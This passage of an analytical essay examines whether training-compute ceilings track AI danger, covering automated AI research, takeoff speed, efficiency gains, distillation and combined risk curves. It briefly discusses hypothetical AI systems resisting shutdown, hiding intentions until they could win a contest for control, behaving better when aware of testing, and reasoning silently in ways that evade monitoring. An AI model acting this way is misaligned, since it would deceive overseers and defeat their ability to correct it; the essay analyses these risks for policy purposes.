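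Data from OpenAI give some reason to doubt that more labour will be enough. *Grendel1209's Shortform* (Grendel1209, 2026) summarises a company report from November. Researchers' use of coding tools and tokens had risen by about 900% since July, and the amount of code per contributor had risen about eightfold, but the number of experiments per researcher had almost levelled off. Grendel1209 treats this as evidence against METR's conclusion, since OpenAI's models are nearly as good as Anthropic's and should give a similar boost.

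A shortage of computing power would produce this pattern, because researchers would write far more code but could not run more experiments. Researchers might instead be choosing their experiments better or running larger ones, and counting experiments would not capture either change.

### What the evidence says about the loop

Tom Davidson works at Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. His *Updates from METR report* (2026) breaks the feedback into three stages and considers what METR's findings imply about each.

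A rise in ability has to produce more research labour. Davidson now thinks this stage is much stronger than he used to, because if METR is right, about two years' worth of ordinary progress on the index gave Anthropic a great deal of extra labour.

The extra labour has to increase total research effort, and how much it does so depends on w. Anthropic sped up without faster growth in training compute, which Davidson takes as evidence against the most extreme view, that extra labour is almost useless unless compute growth speeds up too. He finds it more plausible that compute limits the speed-up to several times today's pace, and a doubling isn't evidence for or against that. Some new methods may also work only at larger training scales, so a company that couldn't enlarge its runs might never discover them.

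The next stage, described by r, is turning this effort into better AI. Davidson has become slightly more optimistic about this stage because some of the recent progress apparently came from research becoming easier. Someone who doubts that AI did much of the work should raise their estimate of r by more. If the speed of progress doubled without much extra labour, while hiring and compute for experiments grew as before, each unit of effort must have achieved more.

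Davidson concludes that progress still may or may not accelerate after full automation. Cotra is more alarmed and notes that if the speed-up compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Davidson's conclusion seems better supported, because METR's figure measures how fast Anthropic is moving now, whereas the threshold depends on whether each improvement brings the next one sooner. A company can double its pace with r × w well below 1, just as a fission reaction below its threshold can produce plenty of neutrons if an outside source keeps supplying more.

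Progress could be dangerous without passing this threshold. If AI did all the research, progress could become several times faster and then stay at that pace, and safety testing might still not keep up.

### Whether automation arrives gradually

Christiano argues against a sudden takeoff because weaker versions of any powerful technology tend to come first. Before an AI exists that is excellent at improving AI, there should be one that is mediocre at it, and companies will use the mediocre one because it is already worth money. By the time the excellent one arrives, the world will already be changing fast. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano made this precise by predicting that world output would double over some complete four-year period before it first doubled within a single year.

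Developers have good reasons to build the weaker versions. They usually test new methods on a small scale before spending heavily on them. A company planning a run with a hundred times its usual compute should first repeat its usual run with the new method, which would cost about 1% as much as the larger run.

Progress at Anthropic has followed this gradual pattern. Claude wrote a few percent of the company's code before February 2025 and over 80% of the code added to its main codebase by May 2026. Claude matched people in the quantity of code it wrote before it roughly matched them in quality. In a test of speeding up a small training program, Claude's average speedup rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to 52 times in April 2026.

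Judgement has improved more slowly, and people still decide which problems are worth working on. Anthropic had Claude models propose the next step at 129 moments when a researcher had taken a poor direction, without knowing what came afterwards. Another Claude model compared each suggestion with the researcher's choice. It preferred the suggestions from the best model of November 2025 51% of the time, and those from Mythos Preview 64% of the time. When the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the AI's suggestion only about 20% of the time.

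The usual reply is that even if every task is automated gradually, the effect on speed can be sudden. A process can only go as fast as its slowest remaining part allows, a principle computer scientists call Amdahl's law. This has already happened at Anthropic, where human review became a bottleneck once Claude was writing most of the code.

The table shows how fast research would go, compared with people working alone, if AI did its share of the human work instantly. The middle column leaves out the time spent waiting for experiments. The last column includes it, on the assumption that it took a tenth of the original time and that AI can't shorten it.

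| Share of human work that AI does | Speed with no waiting | Speed with waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 1.8 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 5.3 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 9.2 times |
| 100% | no limit | 10 times |

Without the wait for computation, going from 90% to 99% automation raises the speed of research from 10 to 100 times the original, a bigger gain than all earlier automation combined. If research judgement is the last tenth of the work and a new model masters it, progress could go from fast to almost instantaneous in one step. With the wait, going from 90% to 99% less than doubles the speed. Whether automating the last tenth would cause a sudden jump in speed therefore depends mostly on how much time researchers must spend on computation. OpenAI's flat count of experiments suggests that this limit may already matter.

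So far, AI's judgement looks like a collection of skills, each improving at its own rate, rather than a single missing ability that will suddenly arrive. But Anthropic's tests cover short decisions inside a project, and choosing a research programme for the next year may be quite different. Anthropic thinks research taste might be one more skill that AI fails at for a while and then acquires.

People outside an AI company might see a sudden change even if the change inside is gradual. Companies use their strongest models internally before releasing them, if they release them at all. A company could build several versions of an automated researcher in a few months, each stronger than the one before, and the public might see only the last.

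### Loss of control as a contest

Some people also expect a sharp threshold because they see loss of control as a contest between people and AI systems, with a point after which the losing side can't recover. An AI that can copy itself to outside computers, earn money and resist being shut down might keep gaining power, while a slightly weaker one would be caught and deleted.

A simple game shows how a contest can sharpen a gradual change. People and an AI each start with 20 coins. In each round, one side takes a coin from the other, and a side with no coins left has lost for good. If the AI wins each round with probability q, it wins the whole game with probability

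1 / (1 + ((1 − q) / q)^20)

| Chance of winning a round | Chance of winning the game |
|---|---|
| 40% | 0.03% |
| 45% | 1.8% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 55% | 98.2% |
| 60% | 99.97% |

The AI's chance of winning the game rises from 10% to 90% as its chance of winning a round rises from 47.3% to 52.7%. If each side had only one coin, its chance of winning a round would have to rise from 10% to 90% to have the same effect. In a longer contest, the better side's small advantage has more rounds to add up.

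The real situation may be quite different from this game. People would have other AI systems to help them, and they begin with control of the electricity, the chips and the police. If AI systems and defenders vary in strength, there is no single point at which everyone loses. A contest also happens only if an AI tries to take control, which depends on the goals it picked up in training as well as on its ability.

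However, the threshold could be harder to see because an AI that wanted control and understood its position would have a reason to behave well until it was likely to win. Failed attempts by weaker systems would normally warn of this danger, but a patient AI would not make any. This argument requires an AI that plans over long periods and hides its intentions well. Weaker models that are worse at waiting should reveal their intentions first, if someone is watching and takes the incidents seriously.

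Self-improvement could also weaken human control without any deliberate bid for power. Anthropic warns that the rare faults in today's models could become more common and harder to understand as models build their successors. As in a fission chain reaction, the faults die out if developers remove them faster than each generation of models adds to them, and otherwise grow. The threshold then depends on how good the checks are, and two companies with equally capable models could be on different sides of it.

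### Where such a threshold would lie

If self-improvement has a sharp threshold, the important question for a compute ceiling is whether that threshold falls at a particular size of training run.

A larger training run can produce a model that is able to take over more of the research. With methods and everything else held fixed, there could therefore be a training run just large enough to produce a model that closes the loop, and R(C) could rise steeply there. A larger run doesn't change the returns to research, r, which depend on how hard it is to find better methods, and it doesn't directly change w, the value of labour without extra experiments.

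But what that model can achieve depends heavily on how many chips the company has. If the model needs 10^12 FLOP per token and produces 100 tokens a second, one copy running all year uses about 3 × 10^21 FLOP. A company that uses 10^27 FLOP a year to run the model can have about 300,000 copies doing research at once, while a company that uses 10^25 can have about 3,000. Both companies run the same model, which took the same compute to train. The company with more compute can probably also run many more experiments, so it might have a self-sustaining research programme when the other does not.

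Conversely, a company could add research labour without training a larger model, by buying chips or reducing the compute its existing model needs to run. Anthropic expects that once AI can build its successors, the pace of progress will depend largely on the availability of compute and on discoveries that make training and running models more efficient. The relevant compute is the company's whole supply, including what it uses for experiments and for running AI researchers, which is why some proposals also limit research compute.

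In 2026, AI's role in research has already proved only loosely connected to the size of training runs. Claude's share of research work rose steeply, although Anthropic's frontier models have mostly stayed within 10^26 FLOP. A larger run for Mythos Preview could have contributed, but METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the speed-up, so tracking run sizes would not have predicted it.

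Anthropic's own policy uses a different measure. According to Cotra, the company counts progress as "dramatically" accelerated when overall ability improves at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra thinks METR's findings show that Anthropic has already crossed this line. METR's reviewers think Anthropic's models may have crossed an early-warning threshold by mid-July, although they agree with the company that the catastrophic risk from those models was low (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

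The factor of two is a cutoff that people chose, and it doesn't mark the point where r × w passes 1. But it does track the quantity that would change if the feedback took hold. A company could reach it with a training run of 10^26 FLOP and a very large stock of chips, while another could train at 10^27 FLOP and stay below it.

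## Why the same training compute can yield different levels of danger

Even if danger began at one exact level of ability, that level would not correspond to a fixed number of FLOP. The training compute needed to reach it would fall over time, because developers keep finding better methods. It would also depend on how a developer divides compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning, what text the model learns from, and what people let the finished model do.

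### Better methods lower the threshold

Let C*(0) be the training compute at which danger begins with today's methods. If developers can reach the same ability with g times less compute each year, then after t years danger begins at

C*(t) = C*(0) / g^t

If the initial danger point C*(0) is 10^26 FLOP and efficiency triples every year, the danger point falls to 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP after one year and 1.1 × 10^25 after two. It reaches 10^25 after log 10 / log 3 ≈ 2.1 years.

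Developers usually enlarge their training runs while methods are improving. Suppose today's largest run uses a hundredth of the compute at which danger begins. If runs grow fivefold a year and methods don't improve, developers reach the danger point in 2.9 years. If efficiency also triples each year, the gap shrinks by a factor of fifteen a year, and developers reach the danger point in 1.7 years.

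Estimates of g vary a lot. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that better methods had made pretraining 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Whitfill argued in 2025 that this could be about ten times too high, because models with newer methods also tended to be larger. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues removed individual improvements from small models to measure how much each one had helped. Even with estimates from other research added, the improvements accounted for less than a hundredfold gain at small scale. At the other extreme, *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) mentions rumours of tenfold gains each year.

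The table converts these figures to yearly rates, along with Patel and Han's result for small models.

| Estimate | Total gain | Gain per year | Years for the danger point to fall tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, small models, 2012–2023 | under 100× | under about 1.5× | over 5.5 |
| Patel and Han, small models, 2019–2025 | 44× | 1.9× | 3.7 |
| Ho and colleagues, with Whitfill's correction | about 2,200× | 2.0× | 3.3 |
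| Ho and colleagues, 2012–2023 | 22,000× | 2.5× | 2.5 |
| Rumours that Davidson mentions | | 10× | 1 |

Scale may explain much of the disagreement. Gundlach and colleagues compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, which it replaced. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy loss target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one, so the transformer's advantage grew as models improved. They extrapolate that, at 2023 levels of compute, the switch to transformers and a better rule for balancing model size against data account for 88% of the gain they could reconstruct, measured in orders of magnitude. A developer with much less compute would have gained far less from either change.

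If many improvements work this way, the danger point would fall more slowly than past rates suggest once a ceiling stopped training runs from growing. Davidson agrees that past rates are too high but thinks the error is small at today's AI companies, because they probably compare new methods with ones only a few months old. In his hypothetical example, a company trains with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and 3 × 10^25 in 2026. The 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the 2026 model, so the new methods look about 3.3 times as efficient. At 2025's level of compute, they are still 2.5 times as efficient.

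Improvements that work better at scale also make the risk curve slightly steeper. In Davidson's made-up example, a design called mixture of experts, which uses only part of the model for each token, reduces the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 at 10^20 FLOP and a factor of 4 at 10^25. On that trend, a rise in risk that spans two orders of magnitude of compute with the old design would span about 1.8 with the new one.

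The formula's constant g is also only an average. Gundlach and colleagues attribute a 352-fold gain to the switch from LSTMs to early transformers alone. A comparable discovery today could lower the danger point by a factor of more than 100 as soon as developers adopted it.

### The compute behind Anthropic's 2026 models

In Anthropic's disclosure of 4 December 2026, co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that pushed the frontier, were trained within 10^26 FLOP, and many used considerably less. He attributed much of the recent gain in ability to better methods, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), and expects progress to speed up further as AI does more of the research, even if training runs don't grow much. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Kaplan thinks a developer might be able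 to stay at the frontier without exceeding 10^26 FLOP in a single run.

"Most" leaves room for important exceptions. In a reply to backslashN, the LessWrong user Vladimir Nesov points out that the statement is consistent with the Mythos and Fable models, and probably Opus 5.5, having used more than 10^26 FLOP. He guesses that the earlier Opus models, up to 4.8 and possibly 5, used less. His estimates are guesses based on prices and chip performance, and the disclosure has already forced him to revise his earlier estimate of about 3 × 10^26 FLOP for the Opus 4 models.

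Epoch AI scores Grok 4, from July 2025, at 146.9 and Opus 4.8, from May 2026, at 157.7. It estimates that Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train. If Nesov is right about Opus 4.8's compute, that model scored about 11 points higher with less than a fifth as much, and a ceiling of 10^26 FLOP would have blocked Grok 4 but allowed the stronger Opus 4.8.

Training a frontier model still takes a lot of compute, even as methods become more efficient. Nesov considers a case where Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and newer methods have since made training about three times as efficient. Matching Fable 5 would still take about 10^26 FLOP, and matching its successor, Fable 5.2, would take more.

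### How developers divide their compute

Two developers with the same methods and total compute could still build very different models if they use different shares of that compute for reinforcement learning. Kaplan shows the effect with four OpenAI models. The table adds Epoch AI's scores, which rank the models in the same order as Anthropic's index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index | Epoch AI's index |
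|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128.8 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.7 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147.1 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.6 |

A rule that banned models with a loss below 0.89 would stop GPT-4.5 but allow o3, which scores 12 points higher on Anthropic's index. A stricter limit of 0.91 would stop both, but no limit could stop only o3, because GPT-4.5 predicts text better. The rule would not account for o3's extra reinforcement learning.

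Claude shows the same pattern. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives scores of 130, 133 and 140 for Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, although the three models had nearly identical pretraining loss.

A ceiling on total FLOP would improve on a loss limit by counting reinforcement learning. But it would treat an operation used for reinforcement learning as equal to one used for pretraining, and there is no reason to expect the two to add the same amount of ability. OpenAI has not published total compute for GPT-4.5 or o3, but GPT-4.5 was so large that it may well have taken more. If so, a compute ceiling would also have stopped GPT-4.5, the weaker model, first.

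How developers divide compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning may also affect whether a model behaves well. Anthropic ran automated tests for misaligned behaviour, which goes against what people intended, on four models from the same generation. 机器之心 reports that scores improved with the size and strength of the pretrained model, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2, where lower is better. Kaplan suggests that a stronger pretrained model learns the right lessons from alignment training more easily. Heavy reinforcement learning, however, can magnify any mistake in how developers set the rewards, and some mistakes are likely across thousands of training environments.

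Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary. Fable 5.2 showed the most awareness that it was being tested, so it may have behaved better than it would outside testing. Stronger pretrained models can also solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor. Two models with the same training compute and the same index score could therefore pose different risks, but it isn't yet clear which kind is safer.

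### Extra computation, tools and teams

People can make a finished model more capable without training it further. The simplest way is to let it use more computation on each problem, so it can reason for longer, try several approaches and check its work. OpenAI sells Pro versions of its models that do this. GPT-5.5 scores 158.7 on Epoch AI's index and GPT-5.5 Pro scores 161.7, a gain equal to about two and a half months of recent progress at the frontier. The gain was 2.1 points for GPT-5.4 and 1.8 for GPT-5.2. The uncertainty ranges overlap, and the versions may differ in other ways, so these figures are only a rough guide to the effect of extra computation.

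An average across many benchmarks can hide larger gains on particular tasks. Extra computation helps most when the model can check whether an attempt worked. A model used for hacking can run an exploit, check the result, and try again until one works. Someone planning a biological attack can't test each attempt as quickly.

Tools also let a model do more with the same training. With a search engine, it can look up facts it never learned, and if it can run code, it can use a program for long calculations. Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, measured the difference for Kimi K2 Thinking, which it released in November 2025. On the text questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many academic fields, the model scored 23.9% without tools and 44.9% with them. It may have found some of the answers online rather than working them out, but that could be just as useful to someone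 planning an attack.

Moonshot then had the model make eight attempts in parallel and combine the results, which raised the score to 51.0%. Larger teams of agents can also divide up a project and check one another's work, as OpenAI's 10,000 agents did on the Navier–Stokes problem. Adding more agents doesn't always help, because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes.

Running a large team of copies of a model takes little compute compared with training it. Suppose a model uses 10^12 FLOP per token. Ten thousand copies that each write a million tokens would use 10^22 FLOP, a ten-thousandth of a 10^26 FLOP training run. Someone who could never afford to train such a model might be able to run a large team of copies for a short time, and a limit on training compute would not apply to running them.

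Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* argued in passing that methods like o1's would make smaller models more capable. It added that a proposed California law meant for the next generation of frontier models would probably not have covered the first o1 models. The essay was right that such methods can help smaller models, but they don't make every weak model strong. A model that can't recognise a promising approach may just waste the extra computation.

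### Learning from a stronger model

A developer can also train a model on the outputs of a stronger one, which researchers call distillation. The weaker model, or student, learns to imitate the stronger model's answers, its written reasoning, or the probabilities it assigns to each possible next token. These outputs can guide the student at every step, so it learns more from each example than it would from reinforcement learning, where the feedback is often only whether the final answer was right.

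Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) compares two ways of improving an 8-billion-parameter model that scored 55.0% on a set of competition maths problems. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6% and took 17,920 chip-hours. Distillation from a larger model raised it to 74.4% and took 1,800, about a tenth as many. These figures cover only the last stage of training and exclude the compute used to train the larger model.

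Some recent small models are strong for their size. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B, from April 2026, uses only about 3 billion parameters for each token, yet Epoch AI scores it at 145.0, slightly above o1. Distillation, better methods and better data may have contributed.

Distillation makes it harder to say how much compute a model took. If a developer uses 10^26 FLOP to train a teacher model and 10^24 to distill a student from it, the student could pass under a ceiling of 10^25 even though it depends on a run ten times that size. A ceiling that had applied to everyone from the start would have prevented the teacher's training run, but if countries adopt one now, developers could keep distilling from existing teachers unless a separate rule stopped them.

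Distillation also usually requires a teacher model that is good at the task. It can spread an ability to models trained with less compute soon after the first high-compute model has it, but it is less likely to produce an ability that no model has yet. Reaching a dangerous ability for the first time may therefore take much more compute than copying it a year later.

### Leaving out dangerous material

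Developers can also make a model less dangerous at nearly the same training compute by choosing what it learns from. Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, compared with 33% for the previous model.

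The filter doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but removed only about a sixth of the improvement over the previous model. This is probably because hacking draws heavily on general programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep. Filtering might work better against dangers that depend on rare specialist facts, as some biological dangers may.

How long the protection lasts depends on who controls the model. Moonshot publishes its models' weights, the learned numbers needed to run or modify them, so other people can train the missing knowledge back in. Access to a search engine might also supply some of it without training. A company that keeps its weights private can prevent the retraining and decide which tools its customers may use.

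### What compute still predicts

Training compute still has some use as a measure. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argues that when pretraining was the main source of progress, scaling laws let regulators roughly predict what kind of advance a training run would bring. Reinforcement learning has made such predictions less reliable, but Kaplan still thinks compute may be the most important resource in AI research, even if no single run is very large.

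Compute is most informative when everything else is similar. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder models, which it built by much the same method in 2024, come in six sizes. Epoch AI's scores rise with every step in size:

| Parameters | Score |
|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 87.3 |
| 1.5 billion | 102.4 |
| 3 billion | 107.2 |
| 7 billion | 112.7 |
| 14 billion | 116.1 |
| 32 billion | 119.2 |

A regulator who knew only the training compute of these models would have ranked them correctly, but would have misjudged two models that different developers released in September 2023. Falcon-180B and Mistral 7B both score 112, even though Falcon has 180 billion parameters to Mistral's roughly 7 billion and almost certainly took far more compute to train.

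Specialised models also make it harder to rank models' danger by training compute. A model trained only on DNA or protein sequences might be dangerous in biology at a level of compute where a general model would be harmless. Compute therefore works best for ranking general models from the same period whose developers use similar methods. Most frontier models fit that description fairly well, so compute can still be used to identify the ones that deserve a closer look.

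Some people propose that regulators use this ranking directly, by setting a compute threshold relative to the largest training run so far. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, up from about 30 in April 2025. It estimates that a threshold at a tenth of the largest run to date would cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year, which would be much easier for a regulator to handle.

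A threshold set relative to the largest training run rises as runs grow, while the compute needed to train a dangerous model falls as training becomes more efficient. Suppose both start at 10^25 FLOP, the largest run grows fivefold each year, and efficiency triples each year. After two years, the threshold is 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP, but a dangerous model takes only 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP to train, more than 200 times less. The regulator would still be examining the strongest current models, but many models below the threshold could be dangerous too.

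We can add the setting in which people use a model to the formula for the falling threshold. Let u be the factor by which tools and extra computation at the time of use can replace training compute:

C* = C*(0) / (u × g^t)

If C*(0) is 10^26 FLOP, efficiency triples each year for two years, and u is 3, danger begins at 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP. But u would vary from task to task, and nobody has measured it for the most dangerous tasks.

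A claim that danger begins at 10^26 FLOP is therefore incomplete without a date, a training method and a setting. A complete claim might be that danger begins there for general models built with the methods of December 2026, without distillation from a stronger model, when users can give them internet access and run a thousand copies at once. Researchers could at least try to test that claim, and they would have to test it again if any of those conditions changed.

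## How many separate dangers combine into one risk curve

Even with the date, training method and setting held fixed, the risk curve combines several dangers, because it gives the probability that at least one of them happens. An engineered pandemic, a crippling cyberattack and AI systems escaping human control could each become likely at a different amount of compute. The total could therefore climb gradually even if each danger has a cliff, meaning that its probability rises over much less than an order of magnitude of compute.

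Let s_i be the probability that danger i causes a catastrophe once models are fully capable of it. Let p_i(x) be the logistic curve that carries this danger from zero to its full probability as x, the logarithm of compute, increases. At x, the world avoids danger i with probability 1 − s_i p_i(x). If the dangers are independent, the probability of avoiding all n of them is the product of these terms, so the total risk is

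R(x) = 1 − (1 − s_1 p_1(x)) × (1 − s_2 p_2(x)) × … × (1 − s_n p_n(x))

For small probabilities, this is close to simple addition. Two dangers of 2% each give a total of 3.96% rather than 4%, because both catastrophes might happen and the formula counts that case only once.

### Three invented examples

In all three examples there are five dangers, each with a rise half an order of magnitude wide.

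- Staggered: each danger has a full probability of 2%, and the midpoints are at 10^25.5, 10^26, 10^26.5, 10^27 and 10^27.5 FLOP.
- Clustered: the same five dangers all have their midpoint at 10^26.5.
- One large danger: the midpoints are staggered as before, but the danger at 10^27 has a full probability of 20%.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Staggered | Clustered | One large danger |
|---|---|---|---|
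| 10^25 | 0.02% | under 0.01% | 0.02% |
| 10^25.5 | 1.0% | under 0.01% | 1.0% |
| 10^26 | 3.0% | 0.1% | 3.0% |
| 10^26.5 | 4.9% | 4.9% | 5.1% |
| 10^27 | 6.8% | 9.5% | 15.3% |
| 10^27.5 | 8.7% | 9.6% | 25.2% |
| 10^28 | 9.6% | 9.6% | 26.2% |

The staggered total rises at a nearly constant rate, about two percentage points per half order of magnitude of compute, even though none of the five dangers rises gradually. Both totals end at 9.6%, but the staggered total takes two orders of magnitude to go from 10% to 90% of its final value, while the clustered total takes half an order of magnitude. A fourfold increase in compute centred on 10^26.5 raises the staggered risk from 3.8% to 6.0% and the clustered risk from 0.7% to 9.0%.

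The staggered line is straight only because the gaps between the midpoints match the width of each rise. If the midpoints were two orders of magnitude apart, the total would look like a staircase with long flat stretches. Even then, no step could be taller than 2 points, because a single danger can't add more than its full probability, and a much larger jump would require many of these small dangers to arrive together.

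When one danger is much larger than the others, the compute level at which it appears determines the shape of the curve. In the last column, more than three-quarters of the total increase happens between 10^26.5 and 10^27.5. Extending the earlier steady rise to 5% in a straight line would give about 9% at 10^27.5, but the true figure is 25%.

### Dangers that depend on each other

The formula assumes that the dangers are independent. If they all depend on the same weakness instead, the total risk is smaller and the curve again rises sharply. Suppose the weakness is that governments respond too slowly to any emergency, and there is a 98% chance that they can cope with all five of the 2% dangers and a 2% chance that they can cope with none. The total risk then never exceeds 2%. With staggered midpoints, it reaches 2% at the first cliff, around 10^25.5, and stays flat afterwards, because governments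 that can't cope will already have failed at the first danger.

Real dangers probably share some causes but not others, so the total risk should lie between these extremes. Slow governments would worsen both a pandemic and a wave of cyberattacks, but a shortage of skilled laboratory workers would hinder only the people trying to cause the pandemic.

One danger can also lead to another. Hackers who steal a model's weights can remove its safeguards, which makes the model more useful to someone planning a biological attack. Self-improvement could have a much larger effect. If a model trained with 10^27 FLOP could fully automate AI research, its successors might gain other dangerous abilities without a larger training run. Dangers that would otherwise have appeared at 10^28 or 10^29 FLOP would then effectively begin at 10^27, so the sharp rises in risk would be clustered instead of spread out.

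### How much ability is shared

A common source of ability could also make separate dangers rise sharply at similar scales. Benchmark scores give some idea of how strong this effect is. Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs, where 1 would mean that two benchmarks ranked all the models identically. Benchmarks from different categories correlated almost as strongly (0.68) as those from the same category (0.79).

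Researchers also look for a single factor, meaning a weighted combination of scores, that explains as much of the variation between models as possible. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor explained 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) found 79% for 96 model configurations on twelve benchmarks. The usual figure for human intelligence tests is 40–60%, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026). But in Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the leading factor explains only about half the variation, and *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023) found three separate factors for comprehension, language modelling and reasoning.

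The high figures may overstate how closely abilities are tied together. Developers try to improve everything at once, so new models beat old ones on nearly every test even when the improvements are unrelated. Release date alone accounts for about half the variation in Zhu's leading factor. When Zhu removed the effect of date, the factor's share of the benchmarks' common variation fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, though the sample was too small to rule out no fall at all. Zhu also predicted models' scores on tests of professional work from their scores on the other benchmarks. A plain average explained 77% of the variation and three factors explained 81%, so a single number captures most, but not all, of the information in the scores.

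Krakauer found that the leading factor explained 92% of the variation among eight models from 2023 and early 2024, but 64% among four models from the period when reasoning models arrived. Four models are far too few to establish a trend, but the leading factor should explain less of the variation if the new training methods improve some abilities much more than others.

Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would produce much the same correlations. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on everything, and all a developer can do is raise it. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, and scores rise together because customers want all of them and developers work on each separately. Epoch AI found a little evidence for the contingent world in a weaker second factor. Claude models were unusually good at carrying out tasks on computers but less good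 at vision and advanced mathematics, which fits Anthropic's focus on coding agents.

The difference matters for dangerous abilities because hardly any customers want them. In a deep world, they would emerge along with all the other abilities. In a contingent world, each would emerge when developers happened to work on the ordinary skills behind it, so there would be little reason to expect several at the same amount of compute.

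*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) found that within each model family, the main factors rise in a straight line with the logarithm of compute. Models in a family are built in the same way, so release date can't explain this pattern. A larger run seems to improve many abilities together, at a steady rate. The study covered 2024 models and standard benchmarks, so the result may not extend to long tasks or to models that had a lot of reinforcement learning.

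### Tests of dangerous knowledge

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) compared the general ability of 26 chat models with their scores on tests of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and hacking. It had estimates of training compute for 21 of them. It also tested how well models resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

| What was tested | Correlation with general ability | Correlation with training compute |
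|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology knowledge | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Hazardous chemistry knowledge | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Hacking knowledge | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Resistance to jailbreaks written by people | −0.31 | −0.15 |
| Resistance to jailbreaks written by an AI | −0.43 | −0.23 |

(Ren and colleagues report the first three rows with a minus sign, because they give a model a higher score for knowing less.)

Hazardous knowledge correlated more strongly with general ability than ordinary benchmarks did with one another, which was 0.68 on average. This is the best evidence that dangerous abilities share a source, but it comes from models more than two years old and covers what the models knew, not what people could do with their help.

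Even if dangerous abilities are highly correlated, the sharp rises in risk they cause can occur at different scales. Pupils' marks in addition and calculus might both depend entirely on mathematical talent, yet pupils learn addition years before calculus. Similarly, a single general ability could determine the order in which dangers appear, with long gaps between them. The size of the gaps depends on how difficult each dangerous task is.

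A gap in difficulty can also be large when measured in compute but short in time. Suppose one dangerous task is ten points harder than another on the Epoch Capabilities Index. At the Llama 3.1 rate of three to ten points per tenfold increase in compute, the two dangers would be one to three orders of magnitude of compute apart. But better methods also raise scores, and at the recent pace of 14 points a year, the dangers would arrive only about nine months apart. People might feel that both had arrived at once, even though the risk curve for fixed methods was gradual.

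Because these dangers depend on the same underlying ability, one large step can cross several thresholds at once. If the thresholds were spread over ten points on Anthropic's own index, a step like the one to Claude Mythos Preview, about eight points, could cross most of them before anyone had studied the first danger.

*BioTIER* (2026) notes that OpenAI put GPT-5.5 in its "High" category for both biology and cybersecurity. This doesn't show that both abilities emerged at the same amount of compute, since OpenAI had already given ChatGPT agent the "High" label for biology as a precaution.

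### What keeps the cliffs apart

The remaining obstacles differ by danger. For biological attacks, they are mainly the need for laboratory skill and the small number of people willing to attack. For hacking, they are active defenders and patched software. Overcoming one set of obstacles does little to overcome the other.

SecureBio, a group that tests AI for biological risk, describes an experiment based on one of its benchmarks in *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks*. A computer script for assembling DNA worked in all three runs, and sequencing confirmed the results. SecureBio stresses that the experiment did not test many significant barriers to making and using a dangerous pathogen. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* likewise calls high scores on written tests highly ambiguous. Scores in biology and hacking could therefore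 rise together for years while the harms arrived at very different times.

Defences can move the cliff for one danger without moving the others. Suppose every tenfold increase in compute makes a hacker's attempt ten times as likely to succeed. Better software repair that stops nine out of ten of those attacks would then move the hacking cliff to ten times as much compute, but it wouldn't affect the risk of pandemics. Developers' own safeguards also seem to depend on more than a model's general ability. In Ren's data, resistance to jailbreaks was only loosely related to ability, and the more capable models were slightly easier to trick. Two developers with equally capable models could therefore face different dangers, depending on which safeguards each had worked on.

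For deliberate misuse, the staggered example is probably the most realistic. Models' biological knowledge passed that of experts in 2025, while their hacking ability jumped sharply in 2026, and neither has led to a catastrophe so far. The evidence for a shared general ability is strong enough to expect some of the cliffs to fall close together, but not to expect all of them to coincide. SecureBio now publishes an index of models' biological ability, calculated by the same method as the ECI. Plotting that index against the ECI for models that differ mainly in compute would be a more direct test than any of the correlations above.

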